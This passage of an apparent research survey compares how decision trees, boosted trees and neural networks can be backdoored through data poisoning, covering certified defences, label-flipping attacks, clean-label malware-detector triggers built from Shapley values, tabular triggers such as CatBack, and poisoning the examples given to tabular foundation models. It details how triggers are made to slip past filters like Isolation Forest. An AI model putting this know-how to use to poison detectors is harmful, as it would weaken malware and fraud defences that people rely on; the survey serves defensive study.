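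There is little reason to expect the same protection against a backdoor, since voting among the trees of a single forest did not stop the white square. If 5% of the data carries a trigger, so does about 5% of each part. Even when all 21 forests agree, their vote is guaranteed to withstand only 10 poisoned rows. Splitting the 400 poisoned images from the white-square experiment among 21 forests would put about 19 in each training set, and Vos and colleagues' ordinary tree learned its trigger from about one poisoned example.

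Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, divide the columns of the data among the models instead of the rows. Each model uses only some of the features, so a trigger that uses three features can corrupt at most three votes, even if every training row contains it. A feature that the attacker changes in both the training data and the test input can still corrupt at most one vote.

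Hammoudeh and Lowd trained boosted trees with LightGBM on weather records with 128 features, and counted a temperature prediction as correct if it was within 3°C. With a median guarantee covering four features, 76.1% of predictions were correct. With a guarantee covering one feature, this rose to 85.3%. A guarantee of four would just cover the TTL trigger, which can affect the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. However, the main version assumes that the attacker does not change the training labels. They proved the guarantee mathematically and did not plant a trigger to test it.

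### Certificates for a single tree

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents Antidote, a tool that can prove that an ordinary tree's answer to a given input would survive some poisoning. If up to n training rows may be malicious, the clean dataset could be any version of the training set with up to n rows removed. There are far too many versions to train a tree on each, so Antidote calculates with ranges of values.

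Suppose a leaf contains nine examples, seven white and two black, and up to two of them may be malicious. Removing two white ones leaves 5 out of 7 white, and removing both black ones leaves only white. The share of white therefore stays between 0.71 and 1, above one half, so the leaf predicts white whichever examples are malicious. Antidote treats splits the same way, keeping every split that could be the best in some version of the data.

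For trees of depth 2 that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, Drews and colleagues proved that up to 64 malicious images among the 13,007 used for training could not change the answers for 38 of 100 test images. For one digit, the proof held for 192 malicious images. A failed proof does not mean that an attack exists, since the ranges may be too wide. Guarantees are harder to prove for deeper trees, and Vos and colleagues point out that at depth 4, four poisoned rows are often enough to reduce the guaranteed accuracy to zero.

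*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extends the method to flipped labels and missing rows. With up to 0.2% of the labels flipped, the extended method certified 70.2% of predictions on Adult Income, a table of census data, but only 47.8% on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. The classes in COMPAS are harder to separate, so a few flipped labels can change more of the predictions.

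Neither paper tests triggers, and proofs about clean inputs are of limited use against a backdoor. A certificate for a digit without the trigger does not cover the same digit with the trigger, and the defender would have to run a new proof for each input.

### Timber: damaging trees without a trigger

Calzavara and colleagues study an attacker who wants to make a tree or forest less accurate overall. The attacker knows the training data and settings and can flip some labels. A simple method is to flip each label in turn, retrain, keep the flip that does the most damage, and repeat. For 5,000 rows and 500 flips, this means training up to 2.5 million trees.

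Their attack, Timber, produces the same result faster. Flipping one label rarely changes the splits near the root, so Timber identifies which part of the tree could change and retrains only that part. The table shows the effect of flipping 10% of the labels on random forests of up to 15 trees. The F1 score combines the share of positive cases that the model detects with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

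| Dataset | F1 before | F1 after Timber | With relabelling | With separate training subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 (molecules) | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The relabelling defence gives a training row the label of its nearest neighbours if enough of them agree. The other defence trains models on small subsets of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Both helped, but only the breast cancer model recovered almost completely, probably because a single test is enough to separate its classes well.

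For comparison, *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* reports that flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered a single forest's accuracy on Spambase by only about three percentage points. The measures and forest sizes differ, but the gap suggests that forests tolerate wrong labels much less well when an attacker chooses them. Leaf pruning would probably not repair the damage, because clean data also reach many of the leaves that give wrong answers.

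Timber is hard to extend to boosted trees, because each tree learns to correct the errors of the trees before it. A flipped label can change the earlier trees and so change the errors that every later tree is trained on, which means that retraining part of one tree is not enough.

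## Malware detectors: boosted trees compared with a neural network

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker could mislabel the poisoned rows. Someone who poisons a malware detector by submitting files to a public platform usually cannot, because antivirus engines assign the labels. Severi and colleagues designed a clean-label attack for this situation and tested it on boosted trees and a neural network using the same data. The numbers below come from the final 2021 version of their paper, which first appeared in 2020.

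In a dirty-label attack, the attacker would have to submit malware that the engines label harmless, which would already require a way to evade them. The attacker therefore submits harmless programs that carry the trigger and receive correct labels.

Attackers can sometimes influence the labels in training data. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) placed small, known malicious files inside harmless Android apps, and about 20 antivirus engines on average then flagged each app as malware. Mislabelling 1% of the training data this way could lower a detector's performance by 15% at low false-alarm rates. But a backdoor that hides malware needs malware to be labelled as harmless.

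### What a tree can learn from correct labels

A decision tree is much less likely to learn a clean-label trigger than a dirty-label one. Suppose 550 harmless files reach a node and 50 of them carry the trigger. The node is already pure, so no split can lower its impurity, and the tree does not split on the trigger.

Now suppose that 500 malicious files reach the same node. Splitting off the 50 triggered files lowers the Gini impurity only from 0.499 to 0.476, whereas the trigger split in the digit example with wrong labels lowered it from 0.165 to zero. If an ordinary feature separates the two classes better, the tree will split on that feature instead. A tree is therefore most likely to learn a clean-label trigger when the other features leave harmless and malicious files mixed. Boosted trees fit errors instead of reducing impurity, but a file that they already classify correctly also has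 little effect on their training.

### Shapley values

Severi and colleagues use Shapley values to find a trigger that the model will learn. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a result among the things that contributed to it. For example, suppose a detector has two features, file size and the number of web addresses in the file. Its score for some file is 0 with neither feature, 1 with the size alone, 2 with the web addresses alone and 5 with both. The size raises the score by 1 if it is added first and by 3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. The web addresses raise the score by 2 or 4, so their Shapley value is 3. The two values sum to the full score of 5.

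Thousands of features have far too many possible orders to try them all, so Severi and colleagues use SHAP, a software tool that approximates the values. A positive value means the feature pushed the model's prediction towards "malware", and a negative value means towards "harmless".

The simpler way to build a trigger is to choose each feature and its value separately. The attacker adds up the absolute Shapley values of each feature over all training files and takes the features with the highest totals, because the model relies on them most. For the values, Severi and colleagues tried two rules:

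- Take the rarest value that occurs in the data.
- Take a neutral value, one that is fairly common but pushes the score little in either direction. If c is the number of times a value occurs and φ stands for its Shapley values, this rule minimises 1/c + Σ|φ|.

Both rules produce a conspicuous trigger. Each value exists in some real file, but once the trigger includes three or four features, no real file has the whole combination.

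The blended strategy avoids this by choosing one feature and its value at a time. The attacker picks the feature that most strongly favours a "harmless" classification, gives it a common value that also favours it, and excludes all files without that value. The attacker then picks the next feature and value using only the remaining files. Real harmless programs therefore contain the finished combination, and hundreds or thousands of them still matched triggers of up to 32 features.

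### LightGBM against EmberNN

The training data were 600,000 labelled Windows programs from EMBER, half of them malicious, with 2,351 features each. The boosted model was LightGBM with its default settings, which gave 100 trees of 31 leaves. The network, EmberNN, had four fully connected layers and used 50% dropout. Without poisoning, the network did slightly better, with an F1 score of 0.991 against 0.986 for LightGBM.

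The table shows attack success rates on malware that the unpoisoned detector had caught. Each rate is an average over five runs with 6,000 poisoned files, or 1% of the training data.

| Model | Trigger features | Rare values | Neutral values | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 4 | 69.1% | 59.7% | 45.7% |
| LightGBM | 8 | 85.1% | 97.2% | 76.3% |
| LightGBM | 16 | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
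| EmberNN | 16 | 66.5% | 63.2% | 88.9% |
| EmberNN | 32 | 87.9% | 79.6% | 94.9% |
| EmberNN | 128 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 99.2% |

LightGBM missed more than 97% of malicious files carrying a trigger of eight neutral values, and about 60% when the trigger had four. With only 1,500 poisoned files (0.25%), the eight-feature trigger still succeeded 69% of the time. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and false alarms hardly increased.

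EmberNN was harder to attack than LightGBM. These results allow a direct comparison only for triggers of 16 features. At that size, every kind of trigger worked almost perfectly on LightGBM, while success rates on EmberNN ranged from 63% to 89%. Under the most effective attack, EmberNN detected 5.05% of the triggered malware when the trigger used 32 features and about 0.75% when it used 128.

Adding more poisoned files did not always make the attack on the neural network more successful. Using 16 neutral values, the attack succeeded 79% of the time with 3,000 poisoned files, 63% with 6,000 and 46% with 12,000.

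The attacker did not need the victim's model to compute an effective trigger. When Severi and colleagues computed a blended 16-feature trigger on EmberNN and used it against LightGBM, the detection rate for triggered malware fell by about 82 percentage points at a 1% poisoning rate. Triggers computed on LightGBM also worked against EmberNN, though less well. Having only a fifth of the training data reduced the attack's effect by about four percentage points.

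### Triggers that work without any poison

Severi and colleagues do not report how much malware the triggers hide from an unpoisoned detector. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) measured this baseline on a similar network trained on EMBER. Without poisoning, the conspicuous triggers hid no malware, while the blended ones hid 56% of it with 4 features, 74% with 8 and 81% with 16.

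The blended trigger with 16 features succeeded against EmberNN 88.9% of the time, but if its baseline was also around 81%, the backdoor added only about eight percentage points. A high baseline would be unsurprising, because the blended strategy picks values that the model already associates with harmless files. Tian and colleagues found that a blended trigger with 32 features hid almost 99% of the malware from an Android malware-detection neural network before any poisoning.

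The conspicuous triggers allow a fairer comparison. Their success rates of 63% to 67% on EmberNN probably come almost entirely from the backdoor, and their rates on LightGBM were close to 100% with the same number of features. Baselines for LightGBM would still be useful, because a trigger made of its most important features could affect many trees at once. The whole model contains only 3,000 tests, with 31 leaves per tree.

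### An attacker with 17 features

In practice, an attacker has to change real programs rather than edit their feature values directly. Most EMBER features are hashes, which an attacker can hardly control, and many others depend on each other, which left Severi and colleagues with 17 that they could set freely. They built a tool that writes a trigger into a Windows program. In a sandbox test of the LightGBM trigger, the tool added it to 75 of 100 harmless files and 47 of 100 malicious ones without changing their original behaviour.

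This restriction removed LightGBM's apparent disadvantage. At a 1% poisoning rate, the trigger with rare values succeeded 41% of the time on LightGBM and 59% on EmberNN. The blended trigger succeeded only 17% of the time on LightGBM and 15% on EmberNN. When the attacker also had to compute the trigger on the other type of model, the rates were 45% for LightGBM and 43% for EmberNN.

Small differences between these figures mean little, because the results probably vary by ten points or more between runs. An attacker who could only query LightGBM reached 55%, while an attacker with full access and the same strategy reached 44% in a separate set of results, even though Severi and colleagues describe the query-only attacker as slightly weaker.

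### Choosing which files to poison

Severi and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen harmless files. Tian and colleagues argue that most files poisoned this way do little to implant the backdoor, because the model can learn to classify a typical harmless file without using the trigger. They instead poison a harmless file only if fewer than 1% of harmless files look at least as unusual for their class. The trigger consists of rare values for features that have the same value in most files.

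With 30 such files and a four-feature trigger, the attack on the EMBER network succeeded 99.8% of the time. With a 16-feature trigger, one poisoned file was enough for a 100% success rate. The baseline success rate for these triggers was zero, so the poison caused the effect. Adding many typical harmless files made the attack less effective, which may explain why more poison sometimes lowered the success rate against EmberNN.

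Unusual files should matter for boosted trees too, because each new tree is trained to correct the current model's errors. With the usual loss for two classes, the error on a harmless file equals p, the probability of malware that the model gives it. A harmless file that resembles malware, with p = 0.9, therefore contributes 90 times as much error as an ordinary one with p = 0.01, and a split on the trigger can remove that error.

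Tian and colleagues nevertheless found their attack relatively ineffective against LightGBM, even with 6,000 poisoned files. They attribute this to the if-then rules of tree models. But they built the triggers for this test with a neural network and separate data, and used only 16 editable features. These restrictions may have mattered as much as the type of model, since Severi and colleagues also had limited success in a similar test.

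In a more recent experiment, the attacker has access to LightGBM itself. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, trained it on 120,000 programs from the 2018 version of EMBER and on 208,000 64-bit Windows programs from the 2024 version. They used 17 and 19 editable trigger features, respectively, and a poisoning rate of 1%. On the newer data, a trigger with rare values succeeded 15.7% of the time when they poisoned random harmless files, and 99.1% when they chose harmless files similar to malware. They changed only feature values and did not build working programs.

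Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the idea further in *RAMP*. They attack neural detectors that read a program's raw bytes, and they alter harmless programs to look more like malware before adding the trigger.

These results don't show that either trees or networks are harder to backdoor in general. EmberNN was harder to backdoor than LightGBM when the attacker could change any feature and poisoned random files. With 17 features the order was unclear, and with carefully chosen files both kinds of model failed almost completely. Each experiment also used only one design of each kind, and none varied dropout, the number of trees or the minimum leaf size, any of which might change the result. For instance, LightGBM's default minimum of 20 examples per leaf would stop it from giving a single poisoned file its own leaf, whereas one file was enough to backdoor the network.

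### Filters that miss the blended trigger

A company that suspects poisoning can try to filter the training data before training its detector. Severi and colleagues tested three filters on their 17-feature attacks. Trees have no activations, so the researchers ran the filters on the 32 most important features instead. Each training set contained 6,000 poisoned files among the 300,000 files labelled harmless.

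Spectral Signatures, which worked well on images, was nearly useless here. When the trigger used rare values, it removed 962 poisoned files along with 45,000 harmless ones. Deleting 15% of the harmless class at random would have removed about 900 poisoned files. For the blended trigger, Spectral Signatures removed 328 poisoned files, fewer than random deletion would have.

The second filter, HDBSCAN, looks for dense clusters, on the assumption that poisoned files resemble one another. It removed 3,825 of the files with rare values, but also more than 100,000 clean ones. LightGBM still missed about a quarter of the triggered malware after retraining.

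Isolation Forest did much better. It splits the data at random and flags the examples that end up alone after only a few splits. It found all 6,000 files with conspicuous triggers but also removed about 11,000 clean files. The retrained LightGBM caught 99% of the triggered malware. Isolation Forest found only 204 poisoned files with the blended trigger, close to what chance would give. The defender also has to know which features to examine. When Severi and colleagues used all 2,351 features, the filter found about 1% of the poisoned files.

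The blended trigger's stealth seemed to make it less effective, since with 17 features it fooled LightGBM only 17% of the time. Utomo and colleagues found that an attacker can avoid most of this loss of effectiveness. The table shows their results for harmless files similar to malware. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate without a filter, and the second is the share of poisoned files that Isolation Forest catches.

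| Trigger values | EMBER 2018 | EMBER 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 97.9 / 100% | 99.1 / 100% |
| Neutral | 98.9 / 99.7% | 99.0 / 100% |
| Neutral, from values that occur together | 79.3 / 1.1% | 98.9 / 10.3% |
| At the 95th percentile | 93.7 / 6.3% | 92.7 / 29.1% |
| Blended | 86.9 / 0% | 72.3 / 2.6% |
| From typical harmless files | 42.7 / 0% | 67.2 / 0% |

The 95th-percentile trigger works surprisingly well for a simple rule that sets each feature to a high but not extreme value, without using Shapley values to choose it. Some other results are unstable. On the 2018 data, the success rate for neutral values that occur together had a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs. Utomo and colleagues do not report how well the attacks work after filtering, but a filter that leaves over 90% of the poison in place probably does little to stop them.

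Very small amounts of poison are also hard to filter. When Tian and colleagues attacked the EMBER network, Isolation Forest removed 6,839 clean files and none of the 30 poisoned ones. Seven other defences also did not solve the problem. Training with differential privacy stopped the attack but cut clean accuracy from 99.3% to about 86%, a drop similar to that of private decision trees on digits.

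Tian and colleagues had more success with changing the data. They clipped extreme values and merged rare values with their neighbours, which left few sparse regions where a trigger could be placed. Accuracy on files without the trigger stayed at 99.2%, and small numbers of poisoned files no longer planted a backdoor, but with 2,000 poisoned files the attack still succeeded 59% of the time. The method can be used with any type of model, but they tested it only on neural networks. LightGBM already does a mild version of this preprocessing, since by default it groups the values of each feature into at most 255 bins.

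A buyer without the training data could use MNTD, a defence that trains thousands of clean and backdoored models and trains another classifier to tell them apart. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) found that MNTD could detect earlier malware backdoors, and proposed a backdoor that hides only chosen families of malware. Tian and colleagues report a detection score for their own backdoors of 0.84 on EMBER networks but only 0.53 on Android ones (0.5 is chance). They suggest that Android apps have too many possible trigger features for the defender to cover.

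### PDF files and Android apps

The attack also worked on a random forest and a linear SVM in smaller tests. Severi and colleagues trained a forest on 10,000 PDF files with 135 features each. A blended trigger of 30 features hid 79% of the malicious files at a 1.5% poisoning rate. At lower poisoning rates, the results varied widely between runs. They attribute this to the small dataset and to a faulty editing tool that limited which files they could poison.

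The SVM classified Android apps from the Drebin dataset, which contains 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless ones. Each of its 545,000 features records whether an app contains a particular item, such as a request for a certain permission. To keep the apps working, Severi and colleagues only added items. They computed the Shapley values on a LightGBM model trained on 991 selected features, then used the resulting 30-feature trigger against the SVM. At a 2% poisoning rate, the trigger hid 57% of the malware from the SVM.

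As with the white square on digits, the trigger shifts a linear score by a limited amount, so the detector still catches apps that scored far on the malicious side without it. Each feature is either 0 or 1, so the attacker cannot enlarge the shift by using an extreme value, as the attack that needs only one poisoned row does.

Neither result has a trigger-only baseline, which matters because the triggers were blended. The Android network that classified 99% of malware with such triggers as benign used different data, but it shows how large the baseline can be.

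Tian and colleagues attacked the same two kinds of model with triggers they had built on neural networks. Their attack transferred well to a linear SVM trained on more recent Android apps. On a random forest for PDF files, choosing unusual files to poison clearly helped, but the rare-value trigger was no better than the older ones. It had also lost its advantage on LightGBM. A tree checks only which side of a threshold a value falls on, so making a value more extreme changes nothing once it is past the last threshold. A network or linear model without a cap on its inputs responds more strongly the more extreme the value is.

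### Network traffic

Bachl and colleagues planted their backdoor in a traffic classifier by changing one packet, but many detectors combine the connections from a time window, such as 30 seconds, into totals, minimums and maximums instead of examining each flow separately. An attacker can't set those numbers directly and has to create connections that produce the trigger values. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), Severi and colleagues describe this as a particular difficulty of poisoning traffic data, in addition to the dependencies among the columns.

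Their attack first finds the features that matter most to the classifier, such as the protocol and port, and picks values for them. A Bayesian network then fills in the remaining fields of each connection so that they are consistent with each other. The attacker adds only correctly labelled traffic and needs no control over the training. They report that the attack is effective at low poisoning rates. The experiments include gradient-boosted trees trained to recognise traffic from Neris, a network of hijacked computers.

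Severi (2024), in *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, describes a defence against both the traffic and the malware attacks. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* presents the same defence. The defender groups the training data into dense clusters on a selected set of features, retrains the model repeatedly, and isolates suspicious-looking clusters. The defender can then remove those clusters, or patch them and keep the data. Unlike Fine-Pruning, the defence doesn't require a neural network, and the tests cover gradient-boosted trees on network traffic and LightGBM on EMBER. Severi reports that it can mitigate the attacks while preserving the model's usefulness.

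## Tables of mixed data: XGBoost compared with transformers

The malware and traffic detectors work almost entirely with numbers. Loan, census and hospital tables also contain categories such as occupation or marital status, which change what an attacker can use as a trigger. Two studies planted backdoors in both XGBoost and neural networks that work on tables: *Tabdoor* (Pleiter and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) and *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025).

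### What a trigger in a table can look like

An attacker can put the same white square on any image because all pixels share one scale. Columns in a table have different scales and meanings. As Pleiter and colleagues point out, 40,000 is a plausible income but an impossible age. The order of the columns also carries no information, so a table has no equivalent of an image's empty corner.

Categorical features restrict the attacker further. Software often stores a feature such as marital status as several yes-or-no columns, one per option, and exactly one of them must be 1. A trigger that set both "married" and "divorced" to 1 would be easy to spot.

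A single column can also affect a prediction far more than a single pixel can. In a dataset of forest plots, Pleiter and colleagues found that a high elevation alone made an unpoisoned neural network predict one forest type. If an attacker used high elevation as the trigger and that forest type as the target class, the trigger-only baseline would be close to 100%.

They tested two kinds of trigger. The first puts a column slightly outside its normal range:

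v = max + 0.1 × (max − min).

For the forest plots, this gives an elevation of 4,057 metres, higher than that of any plot in the data. Such a value never occurs by accident, but anyone who checks the column's range will find it. The second kind of trigger sets three influential columns to their most common values. For the forest plots, these are an elevation of 2,968 metres, a distance of 150 metres to the nearest road and a distance of 618 metres to the nearest wildfire ignition point. Each value is ordinary, but no row in the data had all three.

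A decision tree can isolate an out-of-range value with one test, such as "is the elevation above 4,000?". To isolate a value inside the range, it needs two tests, one just below the value and one just above, so isolating such values in three columns can take six tests. By default, XGBoost allows six tests in a row, just enough for one tree to hold the whole rule. Boosting can also spread the rule over several trees.

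### Tabdoor

Pleiter and colleagues mainly studied transformers, neural networks that use attention to weigh parts of the input against each other. FT-Transformer turns each column into a list of numbers and applies attention across the columns. SAINT also applies attention across rows, so it can use similar rows when classifying a given row. TabNet selects columns in a series of steps, somewhat like a decision tree.

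The main datasets were CovType (the forest plots, with seven forest types), HIGGS (simulated particle collisions) and LOAN (loans from the Lending Club platform). The models were about 95% accurate on CovType, 75% on HIGGS and 67% on LOAN.

With wrong labels and an out-of-range trigger, the attack on the transformers usually had a success rate of almost 100% at poisoning rates below 1%. The number of poisoned rows needed depended heavily on which column contained the trigger. On HIGGS, FT-Transformer learned a trigger in the column "m_bb" from about 20 poisoned rows (0.005%), but did not learn one in the column "jet 1 phi" even from 20 times as many. In-range triggers needed poisoning rates of up to 3%.

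SAINT was the hardest transformer to backdoor. When Pleiter and colleagues switched off its attention across rows, the attack became more effective at the same poisoning rate. They suggest that SAINT treats the trigger as a noisy value and relies on similar rows instead.

They then repeated the attacks on XGBoost. Its clean accuracy hardly changed, and the attacks reached a success rate of 100% at very low poisoning rates, with two exceptions:

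- The out-of-range trigger on HIGGS took effect more slowly and succeeded 96% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate.
- The clean-label attack on CovType succeeded 83% of the time at a poisoning rate that Pleiter and colleagues give as 0.4.

The figure of 0.4 has no unit, but it most likely means 40% of the target class. For clean-label attacks, Pleiter and colleagues measure the poisoning rate as a share of that class, and they write 3% as 0.03 elsewhere. On CovType, the target class has only 6,075 of about 370,000 training rows, so 40% of it is 2,430 rows, or about 0.65% of the training data. If 0.4 meant 0.4%, the attack would have poisoned only 24 rows, which doesn't fit their remark that the success rate grew very slowly.

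A tree learns a clean-label trigger most easily when the other columns do not separate the classes well. The results fit this. The clean-label attack on XGBoost worked almost perfectly on HIGGS and LOAN, where models make many errors, and poorly on CovType, where they make few. The small target class on CovType may also have weakened the attack there.

The success of the in-range trigger on HIGGS is weak evidence of a backdoor, because even an unpoisoned model predicted the target class in most cases when the trigger was present. The success rates also include rows that already belonged to the target class, which make up about half of all rows in HIGGS and LOAN.

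Pleiter and colleagues also attacked DeepFM, a neural network that is not a transformer, and the results varied more between runs. On LOAN, five runs with an in-range trigger and 3% poisoned data gave success rates of 81%, 99%, 95%, 98% and 92%.

### CatBack: turning categories into numbers

The *Tabdoor* triggers use only numerical columns. *CatBack* can change every column, because Tajalli and colleagues first convert each category into a number based on how often it occurs:

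r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1),

where c is the category's count and c_max is the count of the most common category in the column. Suppose a table lists 101 clerks, 61 nurses, 61 teachers and one pilot. Clerks get 0, nurses and teachers both get 0.4, and the pilot gets 1. To break the tie, the method goes through the tied categories in alphabetical order and adds a small step, so nurses stay at 0.40 and teachers move to 0.41. A lookup table converts the numbers back.

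The attack then works as follows.

1. Train a neural network on the converted table.
2. Collect rows from outside the target class. The attacker can use all of them or only those that the network finds most similar to the target class.
3. Search for a single list of changes, δ, that moves these rows into the target class when added to them.
4. Keep each number within its column's limits, and round each changed category to the nearest real one.
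5. Add δ to randomly chosen training rows, label them as the target class and convert the categories back.

Step 3 minimises the average of

−log p(x̂) + 0.1 · ‖x̂ − m‖₁ + 0.1 · ‖x̂ − m‖₂²

over the collected rows. Here x̂ is the changed row, p(x̂) is the probability that the network gives the target class, and m holds the most common value of each column. The first term is small when the network is confident in the target class. The other two are small when the row looks ordinary.

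The search needs gradients, which XGBoost doesn't provide. Tajalli and colleagues therefore computed δ on TabNet, used it to poison the training data, and trained XGBoost on that data. The table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success rate for all four models at a 1% poisoning rate.

| Dataset | Target class | XGBoost | TabNet | SAINT | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | 0 | 85.09 / 99.11% | 85.67 / 97.39% | 85.91 / 90.99% | 86.46 / 96.85% |
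| Adult Census Income | 1 | 85.41 / 98.50% | 85.37 / 82.60% | 85.95 / 92.35% | 86.34 / 98.50% |
| Bank Marketing | 0 | 84.68 / 93.55% | 83.88 / 91.27% | 85.09 / 96.33% | 83.70 / 87.33% |
| Credit card fraud | 1 | 99.96 / 99.93% | 99.93 / 99.71% | 99.95 / 99.90% | 99.95 / 99.99% |
| CovType | 0 | 96.51 / 99.98% | 94.13 / 99.93% | 96.76 / 100% | 95.76 / 99.98% |
| HIGGS | 0 | 77.38 / 100% | 77.70 / 99.98% | 80.70 / 95.00% | 83.98 / 99.99% |

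XGBoost was about as easy to backdoor as the transformers, although the attacker never used it to design the trigger. The poisoned XGBoost model's accuracy on clean data stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the unpoisoned model's. FT-Transformer was 4.5 points more accurate on HIGGS after poisoning than before. Poisoning is unlikely to cause such a gain, so the before and after figures may come from different set-ups.

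The table leaves out the attack that makes credit card fraud look legitimate because a model that ignored the trigger would have about the same success rate. XGBoost's rate was 99.87%, but 99.8% of all transactions are legitimate, and the rate again counts rows that already belonged to the target class. For the same reason, target class 1 is the stricter test on Adult Census Income, where 76% of the rows belong to class 0. The next section describes an attack on fraud detection that failed.

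### How much of the success is due to the poison

Step 3 is a search for changes that make an unpoisoned network assign rows to the target class. The trigger may therefore work without any backdoor, as some image triggers do. Tajalli and colleagues do not report how often the trigger works on unpoisoned versions of any of the models. That rate could be high by design for TabNet, and some of the effect may carry over to XGBoost.

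The comparison with two simpler attacks gives better evidence. One is a version of BadNets that writes fixed random values into a few numerical columns, and the other is the in-range trigger from *Tabdoor*. The table shows attack success rates at a 2% poisoning rate with target class 1.

| Dataset | Trigger | XGBoost | TabNet | SAINT | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | random values | 99.98% | 53.02% | 87.76% | 86.79% |
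| Adult Census Income | most common values | 18.61% | 2.02% | 17.49% | 15.16% |
| Adult Census Income | *CatBack* | 99.51% | 97.11% | 93.38% | 99.62% |
| Bank Marketing | random values | 99.73% | 72.97% | 95.90% | 96.04% |
| Bank Marketing | most common values | 99.31% | 24.23% | 78.10% | 28.84% |
| Bank Marketing | *CatBack* | 97.27% | 88.22% | 100% | 99.91% |

Random trigger values worked better on XGBoost than the optimised trigger, and better on XGBoost than on any of the transformers. Random values aren't chosen to favour the target class, so their baseline is probably lower, though one could still fall in an influential column. XGBoost seems to have been the easiest model to backdoor with a simple trigger on these two datasets. On CovType, HIGGS and the credit card data, the random trigger succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on all four models.

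An in-range trigger works only if its combination of values is rare, and triggers made of the most common values failed on Adult Census Income with every model. Most people in that dataset have no capital gains or losses, and many work 40 hours a week. If the trigger used these columns, many clean rows would already have contained it, and their correct labels would have contradicted the poisoned ones.

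With access to only 10% of the data, the attack in *CatBack* succeeded against XGBoost 95.35% of the time on Adult Census Income, 82.69% on Bank Marketing and more than 99.5% on the three larger datasets.

### A test on Google Vertex AI

Tajalli and colleagues also uploaded poisoned tables to Vertex AI, a Google cloud service. Its AutoML tool cleans the data, then chooses and trains a model without the customer's involvement. At a 2% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 96.99% of the time on Bank Marketing, 98.11% on Adult Census Income and 100% on the other three datasets. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points, and the service gave no warning.

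The attacker in this scenario doesn't need to know anything about the victim's model. But the test again lacks a trigger-only baseline, and it can't be used to compare trees with neural networks because AutoML chooses the model.

### Defences that nobody tried on XGBoost

Both studies tested their defences almost entirely on the transformers. Pleiter and colleagues ran Spectral Signatures on TabNet, where it separated poisoned rows from clean ones in most cases but failed on HIGGS with the in-range trigger. They also ran Fine-Pruning on FT-Transformer with CovType. It cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 4.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.4% to 92.1%.

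*CatBack* was harder to remove. Tajalli and colleagues report that Spectral Signatures failed in more than 75% of cases. They also pruned 90% of the neurons in certain layers of SAINT and FT-Transformer and then fine-tuned the networks. This removed the backdoor from FT-Transformer on the credit card data and lowered its success rate to about 25% on the two smallest datasets, but in the other cases the attack still succeeded 64% to nearly 100% of the time.

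They also report that Neural Cleanse never detected the attack, but only CovType was a real test of this. The other four datasets have only two classes, which caps the anomaly index at about 0.67, below the threshold of 2.

Beatrix, a defence that looks for unusual correlations between a network's activations, probably had the same problem. It flags a model if the logarithm of the model's score is above 2. In 11 of the 12 two-class tests, the logarithm was about −0.394, the logarithm of 0.67, so these results are poor evidence that the backdoor is stealthy.

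XGBoost has no neurons to prune and no activations to inspect, so its owner learns little from any of these tests. Filters that examine only the training data are more relevant because they don't depend on the type of model. On Adult Census Income, Isolation Forest flagged 520 rows as outliers, but none of them was among the 520 poisoned rows. Picking 520 rows at random would have found about ten. The two penalty terms in step 3 probably explain this, because they pull the poisoned rows towards the most common values and make them look more normal than the average row. DBSCAN, which looks for rows outside dense clusters, found 94 of the 520 poisoned rows but also flagged 14,204 clean ones.

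A defender could also search a trained XGBoost model for triggers by trying every value of every column and recording how the predictions change. This needs only the model's outputs. Pleiter and colleagues tried it on TabNet and found that a backdoored model sent every row to the target class at certain elevations. The result was discouraging because a clean model did the same for another class. The search works better if the trigger is in an unimportant column, where no single value should have such an effect. If the trigger uses two columns, changing only one may not activate the backdoor.

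Leaf pruning, which removed a backdoor from a random forest in the intrusion-detection experiments, might also work on boosted trees, since they too have leaves that clean data rarely reach. But *CatBack* keeps its triggered rows close to common values, so clean rows may also reach many of the leaves that carry the backdoor.

A defender who has identified the poisoned rows by other means can remove their influence more quickly than by retraining the model. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) presents a method for adding rows to a finished boosted model or deleting their influence. In one experiment, adding triggered rows to a clean model raised the attack's success rate to 100%, and deleting them returned it to the clean model's level.

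### Poison in the examples given at prediction time

Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative to XGBoost. A developer pretrains a neural network on many tables. Users then give it labelled rows along with the rows they want to classify, much like putting examples in a language model's prompt, and the network classifies the new rows without any change to its weights. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor by poisoning the labelled rows, without touching the pretraining data.

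In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor attack on TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. They gave each model 2,000 labelled network flows from either CIC-IDS2017 or N-BaIoT. Bachl and colleagues also used CIC-IDS2017 when pruning their forest, while N-BaIoT contains traffic from hijacked internet-connected devices. The trigger set certain columns to ten standard deviations above their average, and the poisoned rows were labelled "benign".

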